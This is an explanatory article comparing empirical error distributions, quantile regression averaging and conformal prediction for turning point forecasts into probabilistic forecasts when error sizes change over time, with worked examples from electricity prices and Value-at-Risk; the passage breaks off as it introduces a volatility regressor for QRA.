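# Quantile regression averaging, empirical error distributions and conformal prediction: how they compare when forecast errors change in size over time

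## From a point forecast to a probabilistic forecast, and how the result is scored

Forecasts of tomorrow's electricity price, next month's sales or next week's return on a share are usually point forecasts, which give a single number. A probabilistic forecast attaches probabilities to the values the outcome might take. A power retailer or a bank needs those probabilities because it has to prepare for bad outcomes as well as typical ones. A forecaster who already has point forecasts can turn them into a probabilistic forecast with any of three methods. The empirical error distribution method adds quantiles of past errors to a point forecast. Quantile regression averaging (QRA) regresses outcomes on several point forecasts, one quantile at a time. Conformal prediction sets interval widths from ranked past errors so that coverage is guaranteed under stated conditions. These methods differ most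 when forecast errors change in size over time.

### What a point forecast lacks

Suppose a model forecasts tomorrow's noon electricity price at 80 pounds per megawatt-hour. To judge whether 95 would be a surprise, a buyer also needs the model's past errors, measured as outcome minus forecast. In this example, 5% of those errors were −12 or lower, half were +1 or lower, and 95% were +18 or lower. If tomorrow's error comes from the same distribution, adding these values to 80 gives quantile forecasts of 68, 81 and 98. A quantile forecast is a value that the outcome should stay at or below with a stated probability, so the price should have about a 5% chance of exceeding 98. The outer two quantiles bound a 90% prediction interval, from 68 to 98. The interval extends further above 80 than below because the model's large errors have mostly been underestimates.

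The weak point is the "if". A simple model shows how it fails:

y(t) = ŷ(t) + σ(t)·z(t)

Suppose the outcome is y(t) = ŷ(t) + σ(t)·z(t), where ŷ(t) is the point forecast, z(t) is a random draw from a fixed distribution, and σ(t) is a scale that may change over time. Variation in σ(t) is called heteroscedasticity, or time-varying volatility. Under this model, the correct quantile forecast at level τ is ŷ(t) + σ(t)·q(τ), where q(τ) is the τ-quantile of z. The forecaster therefore needs both the shape of z's distribution and the current value of σ. A pool of past errors mixes the two, because each error is a draw of z multiplied by the scale at that time.

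Suppose z is standard normal and σ is 5 on half of all days and 15 on the other half. The 90% interval should extend 8.2 either side of the forecast on calm days and 24.7 on volatile ones. A forecaster who pools all past errors gets 5% and 95% quantiles of about −19.2 and +19.2, and applies them every day.

In electricity price forecasting, σ can change for several reasons. O'Connor, Bahloul and colleagues (2025), in *The Evolution of Probabilistic Price Forecasting Techniques*, point out that electricity can't be stored efficiently, so supply has to match demand in real time and prices react sharply to wind and solar output, generator outages and transmission limits. Forecasters can see some of this in advance. For the British day-ahead market, Agrawal and O'Sullivan (2026), in *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts*, plotted prices against forecast residual load,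 which is forecast demand minus forecast wind and solar output. The spread of prices widened sharply at high residual load. At 30 gigawatts or more, 40.3% of hours cleared above 150 pounds, while negative prices occurred only below 5 gigawatts. These figures describe prices rather than forecast errors, but only a very good model could keep that spread out of its errors.

In financial returns the usual pattern is clustering, with large moves tending to follow large moves. Lopez (1998), in *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, simulated it with a GARCH model, in which each day's variance h depends on the previous day's variance and squared return ε²:

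h(t+1) = 0.075 + 0.10·ε(t)² + 0.85·h(t)

The long-run variance is 1.5. From that level, a return of 4 in either direction raises the next day's variance to 2.95, while a return of zero lowers it to 1.35. After a shock, the expected excess variance takes about 14 trading days to halve, so a forecaster can use a large loss today to help predict tomorrow's σ.

### Calibration, sharpness and two kinds of coverage

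A forecast is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that outcomes fall at or below the 5% quantile 5% of the time. Sharpness is how narrow the intervals or distributions are, whatever the outcome. Neither property is worth much alone, since an interval from minus infinity to plus infinity never misses and an interval of zero width is perfectly sharp. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, proposed maximising sharpness subject to calibration, and most of this literature follows that principle.

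Their simulation shows why calibration alone is not enough to judge a forecast. In each of 10,000 rounds, they drew a mean from a standard normal distribution and then an outcome from a normal distribution with that mean and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knew the mean. A "climatological" forecaster ignored it and issued the long-run distribution of outcomes every time. Both were calibrated, with 90% intervals that covered 90.0% and 90.7% of outcomes respectively. But the ideal forecaster's intervals had an average width of 3.29, compared with 4.65 for the climatological forecaster.

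Changes in spread cause the same problem and matter more here. Marginal coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the interval across calm and volatile periods together. Conditional coverage is coverage given what the forecaster knew when making the forecast. In the example with σ at 5 or 15, the pooled interval of ±19.2 covers almost 100% of outcomes on calm days and 80% on volatile days. The average matches the 90% target, but the interval is too wide on calm days and too narrow on volatile days.

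Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, complained that most earlier work assumed constant error variance even where the data clearly violated it, and then tested only marginal (in that literature, "unconditional") coverage. Marginal and conditional coverage can differ greatly in practice. In one of Agrawal and O'Sullivan's benchmarks, which applies QRA to point forecasts from a standard autoregressive model, the 90% intervals covered 89.3% of all hours in 2025 but only 6% of the 52 hours in which the price exceeded 200 pounds. The 6% is far below 90%, though it is not strictly conditional coverage, since nobody knew beforehand which hours those would be, and even a perfect forecast would miss more often among hours picked for their extreme outcomes.

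Even when coverage looks right, the narrowest forecast may not be the best. Gneiting and colleagues constructed an example with two periods of different spread in which the forecasts satisfy a condition of calibration on average and have less total variance than the true distributions. It follows from their formulas that the forecast is too narrow in the volatile period and too wide in the calm one. A forecaster who checked overall calibration and then chose the sharpest candidate would choose this forecast over the true distributions.

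### Three scores

Scoring rules avoid that problem by combining calibration and sharpness in one number. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the lowest expected penalty by stating the distribution they believe (reviewed in Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). The three rules below are all proper, and lower is better for each.

Pinball loss scores one quantile forecast. For a forecast q at level τ and an outcome y, it equals

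τ·(y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − τ)·(q − y) if y < q.

For the 95% quantile, an outcome above the forecast adds 0.95 to the loss per unit of distance, and an outcome below it adds 0.05. For the median, both rates are 0.5, so the loss is half the absolute error.

A short calculation shows why the expected loss is smallest at the true quantile. Let F(q) be the probability that the outcome falls at or below q, and raise q by a tiny amount δ. With probability 1 − F(q) the outcome lies above, and the move saves τδ. With probability F(q) it lies below, and the move costs (1 − τ)δ. The expected change is

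(1 − τ)·F(q)·δ − τ·(1 − F(q))·δ = (F(q) − τ)·δ

Raising the forecast q lowers the expected loss while F(q) is below τ and increases it once F(q) is above τ, so the minimum is where F(q) = τ, which is the definition of the quantile. This also holds when F is conditional on whatever information is available, so a forecaster who knows that tomorrow will be volatile minimizes the expected loss by forecasting tomorrow's quantile rather than the long-run one.

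The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, covers a whole distribution. If F is the forecast's cumulative distribution function, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

where 1{y ≤ x} is 1 when the outcome is at or below x and 0 otherwise. It also equals twice the pinball loss averaged over all quantile levels, which is how forecasters with only a grid of quantiles approximate it. It has the units of the outcome and reduces to the absolute error when the forecast is a single point.

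The Winkler score applies to an interval. For a lower bound l, an upper bound u and a stated coverage of 1 − α,

Winkler = (u − l) + (2/α)·(l − y) if y < l, or + (2/α)·(y − u) if y > u,

and just the width when the outcome falls inside. For a 90% interval the penalty is 20 for each unit by which the outcome lies outside. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, show that this is 2/α times the sum of the pinball losses at the two bounds. They also prove that, among scoring functions suited to an interval with equal probability in each tail, it is essentially the only one that treats the two sides alike and does not change when forecast and outcome shift together.

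The forecast from the start of the section, with quantiles of 68, 81 and 98, scores as follows if the price turns out to be 90 or 104.

| Score | Outcome 90 | Outcome 104 |
|---|---|---|
| Pinball loss at 5% | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Pinball loss at 50% | 4.5 | 11.5 |
| Pinball loss at 95% | 0.4 | 5.7 |
| CRPS, approximated from the three quantiles | 4.7 | 13.7 |
| Winkler score, 90% interval | 30 | 150 |

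The CRPS row uses the trapezoidal rule between the 5% and 95% levels, as Agrawal and O'Sullivan do with eleven quantiles, but the three quantiles used here form a crude grid. Scored the same way, the point forecast of 80 gets 9.0 and 21.6. The Winkler score rises from 30 to 150 because the outcome lies 6 outside the interval. One such miss can outweigh several days of narrow intervals, so comparisons on this score need long test periods.

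The scores also show that the pooled interval is worse than the correct intervals, although both have 90% marginal coverage. With σ at 5 or 15, the correct intervals have an average width of 32.9 and an expected Winkler score of 41.3. The pooled interval is 38.5 wide and scores 52.7, about 28% worse.

### Diagnostics and tests

A score ranks forecasts but doesn't show what is wrong with them. To find out, forecasters commonly draw a reliability diagram, which plots the share of outcomes that fell at or below each forecast quantile against that quantile's stated level. A calibrated forecast follows the diagonal, and a point below the diagonal means that the forecast quantile was too low.

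The probability integral transform (PIT) histogram gives much the same information. For each period, the forecaster evaluates the predicted cumulative distribution at the outcome, so an outcome at the forecast's 80% quantile gives 0.8. The histogram plots these values and is flat if the forecasts are calibrated. A U shape suggests that the distributions are too narrow, a hump suggests that they are too wide, and a slope suggests bias. A flat histogram is necessary but not sufficient for an ideal forecast, since the climatological forecaster's histogram was also flat.

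Christoffersen's tests use a series of hits and misses that records whether each outcome fell inside the interval. One likelihood-ratio test checks whether the overall hit rate matches the stated coverage. Another checks independence against the alternative that the chance of a miss depends on whether the previous period was a miss. This dependence arises when volatility clusters and the interval does not widen. Adding the two statistics gives a joint test of conditional coverage.

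These tests often pass a bad forecast. Lopez applied them to 250 days of 1% quantile forecasts, where a correct forecast should average only 2.5 misses. The simulated returns followed the GARCH model above, and each forecast was the empirical quantile of the last 500 returns, ignoring the changes in variance. The coverage test rejected this method in 23.2% of simulations and the joint test in 33.1%. *Evaluating interval forecasts of high-frequency financial data* (Clements and Taylor, 2003) adds that the independence test is inappropriate when volatility follows a regular cycle, as it does in returns within the trading day. Hourly electricity prices also have daily cycles, so the test is probably inappropriate for them too.

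The Diebold-Mariano test compares the accuracy of two forecasts. It averages the difference between their losses in each period, then divides by a standard error that allows for correlation between neighbouring periods. Agrawal and O'Sullivan ran it on daily CRPS for a neural network and a quantile regression forest, a method that builds quantiles from many decision trees. The network averaged 5.59 and the forest 5.85, where lower is better, but the p-value was 0.19, so a full year of hourly prices was not enough to establish a difference. On the Winkler score, where lower is also better, the forest scored 47.8 and the network 51.2. Chance may explain the reversal, but Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data. The choice of score depends on which errors matter most.

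### Right coverage from two wrong quantiles

Interval coverage also can't show which quantiles bound the interval, even when volatility is constant. Brehmer and Gneiting observe that a forecaster can get 90% coverage from any two quantiles 90 percentage points apart, such as the 5% and 95% or the 1% and 91%.

Suppose the point forecast of a price is 80 and the errors are normal with σ fixed at 10. The correct 5% and 95% quantiles are then 63.6 and 96.4. If a forecaster instead states 56.7 and 93.4, which are really the 1% and 91% quantiles, the interval still covers 90% of outcomes. But the price falls below the stated 5% quantile only 1% of the time and exceeds the stated 95% quantile 9% of the time, so a buyer who budgets for the upper bound will run over budget nearly twice as often as planned.

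Christoffersen's tests cannot detect this when applied to the whole interval, because the hit series records only whether each observation fell inside or outside the interval. Separate miss rates for each end and a reliability diagram both reveal it. So does the Winkler score, which has an expected value of 45.7, compared with 41.3 for the correct interval.

This is most likely to happen when errors are skewed. Kath and Ziel (2019) warn in *Conformal Prediction Interval Estimations* that their conformal intervals are symmetric around the point forecast, which could cause problems when the errors are not symmetric. Quantile regression and empirical error distributions instead treat each quantile separately.

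## Empirical error distributions: adding quantiles of past errors

The empirical error distribution method, which finance and much of the electricity literature call historical simulation, has three steps:

1. Collect a calibration sample of past forecasts and outcomes, and compute each error as e(s) = y(s) − ŷ(s).
2. For each probability level τ, find Q(τ), the τ-quantile of those errors.
3. Add it to the new point forecast: q̂(τ) = ŷ(t) + Q(τ).

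In *Empirical prediction intervals revisited*, Lee and Scholtes (2013) find the τ-quantile by sorting the k errors and taking the one at position ⌊kτ⌋ + 1, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With 90 errors, an 80% interval runs from the 10th smallest to the 82nd. If the errors are independent draws from one distribution, a new error is equally likely to land in any of the 91 gaps around the sorted ones. The interval contains 72 of those gaps, so it covers 79.1% of outcomes instead of 80%. Conformal prediction, which usually ranks absolute errors in much the same way, corrects this small shortfall.

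### Why the forecasting model can be wrong

Williams and Goodman proposed the method in 1971 for economic forecasts. At the time, forecasters usually computed intervals from the forecasting model's formulas, which assume that the model is correct and, in most cases, that its errors are normally distributed.

Lee and Scholtes tested how prediction intervals perform when the model is wrong. They simulated series of 120 observations, forecast them from rolling windows of 30, and added a bias of one standard deviation to every forecast. One step ahead, the 80% intervals from the model's formulas covered only 59% of outcomes, while those from past errors covered 78%. The past errors contained the same bias, so adding their quantiles to the forecast shifted the interval to correct for it.

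They also proved that coverage approaches the stated level as the sample grows, whatever the forecasting model. This requires stationary data, meaning data whose statistical behaviour doesn't change over time, and a model fitted to a window of fixed length. If the window grows, forecasts tend to improve, so the early errors overstate the later ones.

A GARCH process with a finite long-run variance is stationary, so the result holds even when volatility clusters. But it concerns only marginal coverage. The error quantiles do not depend on recent observations, which Lee and Scholtes call the method's major limitation.

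It also matters whether the errors are in-sample residuals, left over from fitting the model, or out-of-sample errors, from forecasts of data not used in the fitting. *Sampling distributions of post-sample forecasting errors* (Makridakis and Winkler, 1989) found large discrepancies between the two. Overfitting explains part of the difference. Suppose a linear regression has 20 coefficients and 100 observations, and the true noise has a standard deviation of 1. The residuals then have a standard deviation of about 0.89, while errors on new outcomes at the same predictor values have one of about 1.10. A nominal 90% interval built from the residuals would cover about 82% of new outcomes.

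Out-of-sample errors avoid this, but the forecaster has to refit the model at each past date or keep an archive of old forecasts. *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors* (Zaborowski, Lipiecki and colleagues, 2026) found that refitting multiplied computing time by about 180 to 215. Residuals rescaled for the forecast horizon usually did better on the paper's monthly series.

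### Value-at-Risk in the 1990s

Banks adopted the same idea to measure Value-at-Risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed with only a small stated probability. The implicit point forecast is that the portfolio's value will not change, so past returns serve as past errors. Gurrola-Perez and Murphy (2015), in *Filtered historical simulation Value-at-Risk models and their competitors*, describe a typical large bank's model from the late 1990s. The bank collected daily changes in prices and interest rates over 1,000 days, or about four years, revalued its current portfolio under each day's changes, and reported the tenth-worst loss as its one-day 99% VaR.

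The method was easy to explain and required no assumption about the shape of the tails. It also fitted the regulations, because from 1996 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision let banks set capital for market risk using VaR models that met its standards.

Hendricks (1996), in *Evaluation of Value-at-Risk Models Using Historical Data*, used simulated portfolios to compare the approaches then in use. According to Phelps's (1997) digest summary of the same title, all of them measured risk accurately at the 95% level but tended to understate it at 99%.

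### Long-range energy forecasts

Energy forecasts that look years or decades ahead are a harder case, because there are few past errors and little reason to expect future errors to resemble them. In *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017) studied the Annual Energy Outlook, the US Energy Information Administration's projections of fuel prices, production and demand. They used data from 1985 to 2002 to build distributions for 18 quantities, then scored them by CRPS on the 2003 to 2014 editions.

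| Distribution placed around the point forecast | Quantities for which it scored best |
|---|---|
| Past errors as they stood | 2 |
| Past errors shifted to a median of zero | 4 |
| Normal, mean zero, with the spread of past errors | 9 |
| Normal, mean zero, with the spread of past changes in the quantity itself | 3 |

The standard method, in the top row, came last. Adding the median past error is meant to correct for bias, and it worked in Lee and Scholtes's simulations because the bias there was constant. The agency's bias varied, and the correction made the point forecast worse for most quantities. The shape of the error distribution was also hard to estimate from about 30 annual editions, because an extreme quantile then depends on one or two errors, whereas a normal distribution uses all the errors to estimate a single number.

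Even so, past errors were a much better guide to uncertainty than the agency's high and low scenarios, whose range contained only 14% of outcomes over the test period. The agency does not present those scenarios as prediction intervals, but readers can easily take them that way.

### One pool, two regimes

Most electricity and financial forecasters have plenty of past errors, but these come from periods of different volatility, and a larger sample does not solve that problem.

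Suppose errors are normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 on 80% of days and 3 on the other 20%. The forecaster pools them all. The half-width c of the 90% interval then solves

0.8·P(|z| > c) + 0.2·P(|z| > c/3) = 0.10

where z is standard normal. The solution is c ≈ 2.37.

| | Calm days | Volatile days | All days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct half-width | 1.64 | 4.93 | 2.30 on average |
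| Pooled half-width | 2.37 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| Coverage of the pooled interval | 98% | 57% | 90% |

Volatile days are a fifth of all days but account for about 86% of the misses. Coverage on volatile days is lower than the 80% in the earlier example, where they made up half of all days, because they now contribute a smaller share of the errors in the pool. Ten times as much data would only give a more precise estimate of 2.37.

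### How long a window

The usual first response is to use only recent errors. Suppose volatility in this example jumps from 1 to 3 after a long calm spell. Twenty-five days later, half of the errors in a 50-day window come from after the jump, compared with a tenth in a 250-day window. Both windows give intervals that are too narrow, but the 50-day half-width of about 3.84 covers 80% of outcomes, while the 250-day half-width of about 1.93 covers 48%.

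The short window has too few errors in the tails, though. For n independent errors, the standard error of an estimated quantile is approximately

√(τ(1 − τ)/n) / f(Q(τ))

where f is the density of the errors at that quantile. If the errors are standard normal, the standard error at the 95% level is 0.30 with 50 errors, 0.13 with 250 and 0.07 with 1,000. At the median it is 0.18, 0.08 and 0.04. Estimating the 95% quantile as precisely as the median therefore takes nearly three times as many errors, and the 99% quantile takes almost nine times as many. A window that is long enough for the centre of the distribution may be far too short for the tails.

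Some banks tried to get round this by computing VaR from both a 100-day and a 2,500-day window and using the larger figure. Gurrola-Perez and Murphy point out that no version of the method can forecast a loss worse than the worst one in its window, so its forecasts fall behind if a crisis keeps getting worse.

A large shock may barely change the estimate, because a quantile depends on the ranking of the errors. Pritsker (2001), in *The Hidden Dangers of Historical Simulation*, illustrated this with the stock market crash of 19 October 1987. In a 250-day window, the 1% quantile is the third-worst return. The crash became the worst return, so the previous second-worst moved into third place. That return was almost the same size as the one it replaced, so the value-at-risk (VaR) estimate hardly changed.

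Pritsker then proved a more general result. When a new return arrives, the estimate can rise only if the loss exceeds the current estimate. If a 1% VaR estimate is correct today, the chance of that is 1%. In a GARCH model with normal shocks and variance at its long-run level, variance should rise whenever the day's shock exceeds one standard deviation in either direction, which happens on about 32% of days. So on roughly 31% of days, risk rises but the estimate does not.

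Most of these missed increases are small, but they can accumulate. In Pritsker's simulation of 200 years of daily exchange rates, losses exceeded the 1% VaR estimate only about 1.5% of the time, but the estimates were typically off by about 25% of the true VaR. During one period of about ten weeks, the estimate for a sterling position was too low by at least 40%.

Boudoukh, Richardson and Whitelaw, in *The Best of Both Worlds*, proposed keeping a longer window but giving older returns less weight. After the 1987 crash, this method immediately raised the estimated risk for an investor who owned the S&P 500 index. Pritsker found that it did not at first raise the estimate for an investor who had bet against the index, because that investor had made a large gain on the day and the method estimates risk from the tail of losses. A large move in either direction is evidence of higher volatility,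 but the method ignores that evidence when the move is a gain.

### Separate pools by hour of day

Some changes in volatility depend on the time of day, and a forecaster can handle these by keeping a separate pool of past errors for each hour. A forecast for 6 p.m. then draws only on past 6 p.m. errors. Uniejewski and Ziel (2025), in *The role of probabilistic load and renewable prediction ...*, did this for German electricity demand, wind and solar output, taking error quantiles from a 364-day window. They had to leave out the most recent day because its outcomes were not yet available when they made the forecast.

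Separate pools have fewer errors in each tail. A year of hourly data has over 400 errors above the 95% quantile if the forecaster pools all hours, but only about 18 per pool if each hour of the day has its own. The loss of information is smaller than this drop in counts, since errors in neighbouring hours tend to be correlated.

The same approach would work in the two-regime example if the forecaster knew each morning which regime applied. Separate pools would give the correct half-widths of 1.64 and 4.93. But a year's data would contain only about 73 volatile days, with three or four errors in each tail. In practice, the forecaster would also have to estimate volatility.

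### Dividing errors by volatility

The main fix is to estimate the current scale from recent errors and the shape of the distribution from a long history of errors. This follows from the model in the previous section, in which each error is a scale σ(t) multiplied by a draw z(t) from a fixed distribution.

1. For each past day s, estimate volatility σ̂(s) from the errors before that day.
2. Divide each error by its own day's estimate: z(s) = e(s)/σ̂(s).
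3. Find Qz(τ), the τ-quantile of these standardised errors.
4. Multiply by today's volatility estimate and add the result to the point forecast: q̂(τ) = ŷ(t) + σ̂(t)·Qz(τ).

An error of +6 on a day with estimated volatility of 3 becomes +2, and an error of −1.5 on a day with estimated volatility of 1 stays at −1.5. If today's estimated volatility is 2, these scaled errors become +4 and −3.

Exponential weighting is the simplest way to estimate volatility:

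σ̂²(t) = λ·σ̂²(t−1) + (1 − λ)·e²(t−1)

The decay factor λ usually lies between 0.94 and 0.99. An error's weight halves in about 11 days at 0.94 and 69 days at 0.99. Because the formula squares the errors, large errors in either direction raise the estimate.

Unlike exponential weighting, the GARCH equation in the previous section has a constant, and its weights on the other two terms add up to less than 1. Its volatility forecasts for later days therefore move back towards the long-run level, while those from exponential weighting stay at today's level. With GARCH, the forecaster can also assume that standardised errors are normal and replace the empirical quantile Qz(τ) with the normal quantile, as Zaborowski and colleagues do in their tests.

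In the two-regime example, the error variance jumps from 1 to 9. Twenty-five days later, the exponentially weighted estimate with λ = 0.94 has an expected value of 7.3. If the standardised errors are close to normal, the 90% interval then has a half-width of about 4.4 and covers 86% of outcomes, compared with 80% for the 50-day window and 48% for the 250-day window. The forecaster can still use years of standardised errors to estimate the tails.

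Hull and White proposed this adjustment in *Incorporating volatility updating into the historical simulation method for value-at-risk* (1998), using either formula for volatility. They tested it on nine years of daily data for 12 exchange rates and 5 stock indices, and found it a substantial improvement over the more common versions of historical simulation.

Barone-Adesi, Giannopoulos and Vosper developed a closely related method for longer horizons, called filtered historical simulation, in *VaR without correlations for portfolios of derivative securities* (1999). The forecaster draws a past standardised error at random, multiplies it by tomorrow's volatility to get a return, and puts that return into the GARCH equation to get the next day's volatility. Repeating this for ten days gives one possible path, and thousands of paths give a distribution. For one day ahead, the method is the same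 as Hull and White's, and many authors now call both filtered historical simulation.

Gurrola-Perez and Murphy tested the adjustment on simulated returns from a position in crude oil and gasoil. Over 1,000 days, a correct 99% VaR should produce about 10 exceptions (losses larger than the VaR). Plain historical simulation averaged 12.2 exceptions, and the rescaled version, with λ = 0.97, averaged 10.1. When they raised volatility by 50% for 200 days, the averages were 13.0 and 9.6. But on actual prices for a portfolio designed to have low variance, the plain method had 9 exceptions and the rescaled one had 12. Both methods passed the standard tests, so this difference is weak evidence, but it suggests that the gain is smaller when the data don't come from a GARCH model.

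### Where rescaling fails

Rescaling assumes that standardised errors have the same distribution at all times. Gurrola-Perez and Murphy note that a volatility estimate mostly reflects the centre of the distribution. If the tails lengthen while the centre stays the same, quantiles near the median will still be about right and the 99% quantile will be too low. Noise in the volatility estimate also causes errors in the quantiles. When they applied the method to simulated normal returns, the estimated 99% quantile averaged less than the correct value of 2.33 standard deviations.

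One-off spikes also cause problems, especially in electricity prices. Suppose true volatility is 1 and a generator outage causes a single error of 10. With λ = 0.94, the volatility estimate jumps to 2.6 and is still about 2 eleven days later. If the outage lasted only a day, the intervals will be too wide for weeks.

The method can also have too few extreme errors to draw from. Pritsker tested filtered historical simulation under ideal conditions, with the true GARCH parameters and the true current volatility, by estimating a ten-day 1% VaR from 500 days of data. It understated risk about two-thirds of the time, by an average of about 10% in those cases. A simulation that draws from 500 standardised errors cannot include shocks beyond roughly the 0.2% and 99.8% quantiles. The chance of at least one such shock over ten days is about 4%, and because GARCH then raises volatility for the following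 days, those paths strongly affect the 1% quantile.

Quick adjustment has a drawback for banks and clearing houses, because traders who have to post collateral in line with VaR would face their largest demands for cash just as markets became turbulent. Gurrola-Perez and Murphy found that the highest VaR for a constant position in crude oil futures was 1.69 times the lowest with plain historical simulation, and 2.82 times the lowest with rescaling at λ = 0.97.

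Finally, exponential weighting and GARCH respond only to past errors. If tomorrow's wind forecast implies a tight electricity market after a month of small errors, σ̂ will still be low. The four steps work with any volatility forecast, so the forecaster could use one that includes expected wind or demand, but would then have to build a second model to forecast the size of the errors.

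## Quantile regression averaging: a separate regression for each quantile

Quantile regression averaging (QRA) fits a separate regression for each quantile, so the width of its forecast distribution can change with the point forecasts. An empirical error distribution keeps the same width every day unless the forecaster rescales it with a separate estimate of volatility.

### Quantile regression

Ordinary regression minimises squared errors and estimates the mean of the outcome given the inputs. Quantile regression, which Koenker and Bassett introduced in 1978, minimises pinball loss and so estimates a quantile. For inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, the forecaster chooses the coefficients β(τ) that minimise

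Σ ρτ( y(t) − β₀(τ) − β₁(τ)·x₁(t) − β₂(τ)·x₂(t) − … )

where ρτ is the pinball loss at level τ and the sum runs over the calibration sample. With only the constant β₀, the solution is the sample quantile. With inputs, it is a line or plane that has roughly a share τ of the observations below it.

A fit with k coefficients normally passes exactly through k observations. The other observations affect the fit only through which side of the line they fall on. If a price of 300 lies above the 95% line, changing it to 3,000 does not move the line, which is useful in a market with price spikes.

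### Point forecasts as inputs

Nowotarski and Weron (2013), in *Computing electricity spot price prediction intervals using quantile regression and forecast averaging*, proposed using the point forecasts of several models as the inputs. With m forecasts and a constant, which their later work includes, the quantile forecast is

q̂(τ) = β₀(τ) + β₁(τ)·ŷ₁(t) + … + βₘ(τ)·ŷₘ(t)

The forecaster estimates a separate set of weights for each τ. At the median, the regression is least absolute deviation regression, which forecasters already used to combine point forecasts. The empirical error distribution is also a special case of quantile regression averaging, with a single forecast whose weight is fixed at 1, so that only the constant is estimated.

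The method needs no intervals from the individual models, which is convenient because most models produce only point forecasts, and averaging intervals does not in general give the right coverage.

Suppose a forecaster has two forecasts of tomorrow's price, A and B, and the regressions give

5% quantile: −6 + 0.6·A + 0.3·B

95% quantile: 4 + 0.4·A + 0.7·B

| A | B | 5% quantile | 95% quantile | Width |
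|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 26 |
| 120 | 120 | 102.0 | 136.0 | 34 |
| 75 | 85 | 64.5 | 93.5 | 29 |
| 85 | 75 | 67.5 | 90.5 | 23 |

### Early results and the 2014 competition

Nowotarski and Weron first tried QRA on hourly prices from one zone of PJM, a market in the eastern United States. They combined 12 forecasts and tested the intervals on 114 days. QRA's 90% intervals covered 92.1% of prices, closer to the target than the 94.2% of the best individual model. But that model's intervals were also slightly narrower on average, at 20.7 dollars against 21.1, so it is hard to call them worse. Nowotarski and Weron based their case for QRA on coverage and Christoffersen's tests, and reported no proper score that could have shown which intervals were better.

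The results on Nord Pool, the Nordic market, were much clearer. Nowotarski and Weron (2014), in *Merging quantile regression with forecast averaging to obtain more accurate interval forecasts*, compared QRA with an autoregression (AR) and a semiparametric version of it (SNAR), which does not assume normal errors. QRA combined six forecasts, with four weeks of data to estimate the weights. Weron (2015), in *Advances in probabilistic forecasting of electricity loads and prices*, gives the figures for the 26 test weeks in the second half of 2013:

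| | AR | SNAR | QRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 50% intervals | 77.5% | 61.9% | 49.8% |
| Coverage of 90% intervals | 97.5% | 96.4% | 89.3% |
| Mean width of 90% intervals, euros | 11.14 | 9.33 | 6.78 |

Some of this gain may have come from the short window rather than the regression. A 50% interval that covers 77.5% of prices suggests that the test period was much calmer than the period used to build the interval. In the PJM study, the benchmark intervals used residuals from the whole calibration period. If the same was true here, QRA had the advantage of using only recent weeks, and an empirical error distribution with a four-week window would have been a fairer benchmark.

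QRA became well known through the Global Energy Forecasting Competition of 2014. The competition's price track had 287 contestants, who had to submit 99 quantiles for each hour of the next day. A team from the French utility EDF won with a method that Weron counts as QRA, and Maciejowska and Nowotarski came second with a variant of QRA.

Weron also reports a later study that used the competition's data on electricity demand. QRA combined eight "sister" forecasts, which came from one regression model with different choices of variables and calibration data. Its average pinball loss was 2.85, compared with 3.00 for the best benchmark built on a single model. The Winkler score improved by 5% for 50% intervals but only by 1% for 90% intervals.

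### What can change the width

Subtracting the 5% equation from the 95% equation gives the width of a 90% interval:

width(t) = [β₀(0.95) − β₀(0.05)] + Σ [βᵢ(0.95) − βᵢ(0.05)]·ŷᵢ(t)

In the example with A and B, this is 10 − 0.2·A + 0.4·B, or equivalently

width = 10 + 0.2·(average of A and B) + 0.3·(B − A)

Once the forecaster has estimated the weights, only the level of the forecasts and the gap between them can change the width. The interval widens by 3 when B is 10 above A and narrows by 3 when B is 10 below A. Because the equation is linear, it can't widen the interval for large gaps in both directions, even though a forecaster might expect any large disagreement to signal uncertainty.

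Kath and Ziel remark that QRA does not explicitly account for heteroscedasticity. The algebra supports the word "explicitly", since the equation has no term for volatility. But QRA can still capture heteroscedasticity if the spread of errors follows the forecasts. Suppose there is one forecast and the error scale is σ(t) = a + b·ŷ(t). The correct quantile is then

ŷ(t) + σ(t)·q(τ) = a·q(τ) + [1 + b·q(τ)]·ŷ(t)

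which is linear in the forecast, so quantile regression can fit it exactly. The slope is above 1 for upper quantiles and below 1 for lower ones, and the interval fans out as the forecast rises.

In the two-regime example from the previous section, errors have a standard deviation of 1 on the 80% of days that are calm and 3 on the rest, which are volatile. If the forecast is always 50 on calm days and 100 on volatile days, the equation for the 95% quantile is −1.645 + 1.0658·ŷ, and the intervals are right in both regimes. If the forecast is unrelated to the regime, QRA gives the same pooled interval around the forecast every day, as an empirical error distribution does.

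In real electricity markets, QRA can capture some changes in error size but not others. High price forecasts often coincide with tight supply and large errors, and QRA can learn this relationship. But if errors are large at both very high and very low prices, a straight line can capture the increase at only one end.

QRA also adapts as the forecaster re-estimates the weights on a moving window, but a longer window makes it adapt more slowly. If volatility jumps from 1 to 3 and the forecasts don't reflect the change, the 90% interval estimated on a 182-day window, a common length in this literature, covers about 51% of outcomes 25 days after the jump. The 50-day pool of errors in the previous section covered 80%.

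Maciejowska, Serafin and Uniejewski (2023), in *Probabilistic forecasting with a hybrid Factor-QRA approach*, applied QRA with a 182-day window to German day-ahead prices from mid-2017 to 2023, a period that includes the European energy crisis. They ran Christoffersen's joint test separately for each hour of the day at three coverage levels, and QRA failed every time. They attribute the failures at 50% and 80%, which all their methods shared, to the surge in volatility from 2021 and the poor point forecasts that resulted.

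### Adding a volatility regressor

A forecaster can give QRA the missing information by adding a volatility estimate σ̂(t) as another input:

q̂(τ) = β₀(τ) + Σ βᵢ(τ)·ŷᵢ(t) + γ(τ)·σ̂(t)

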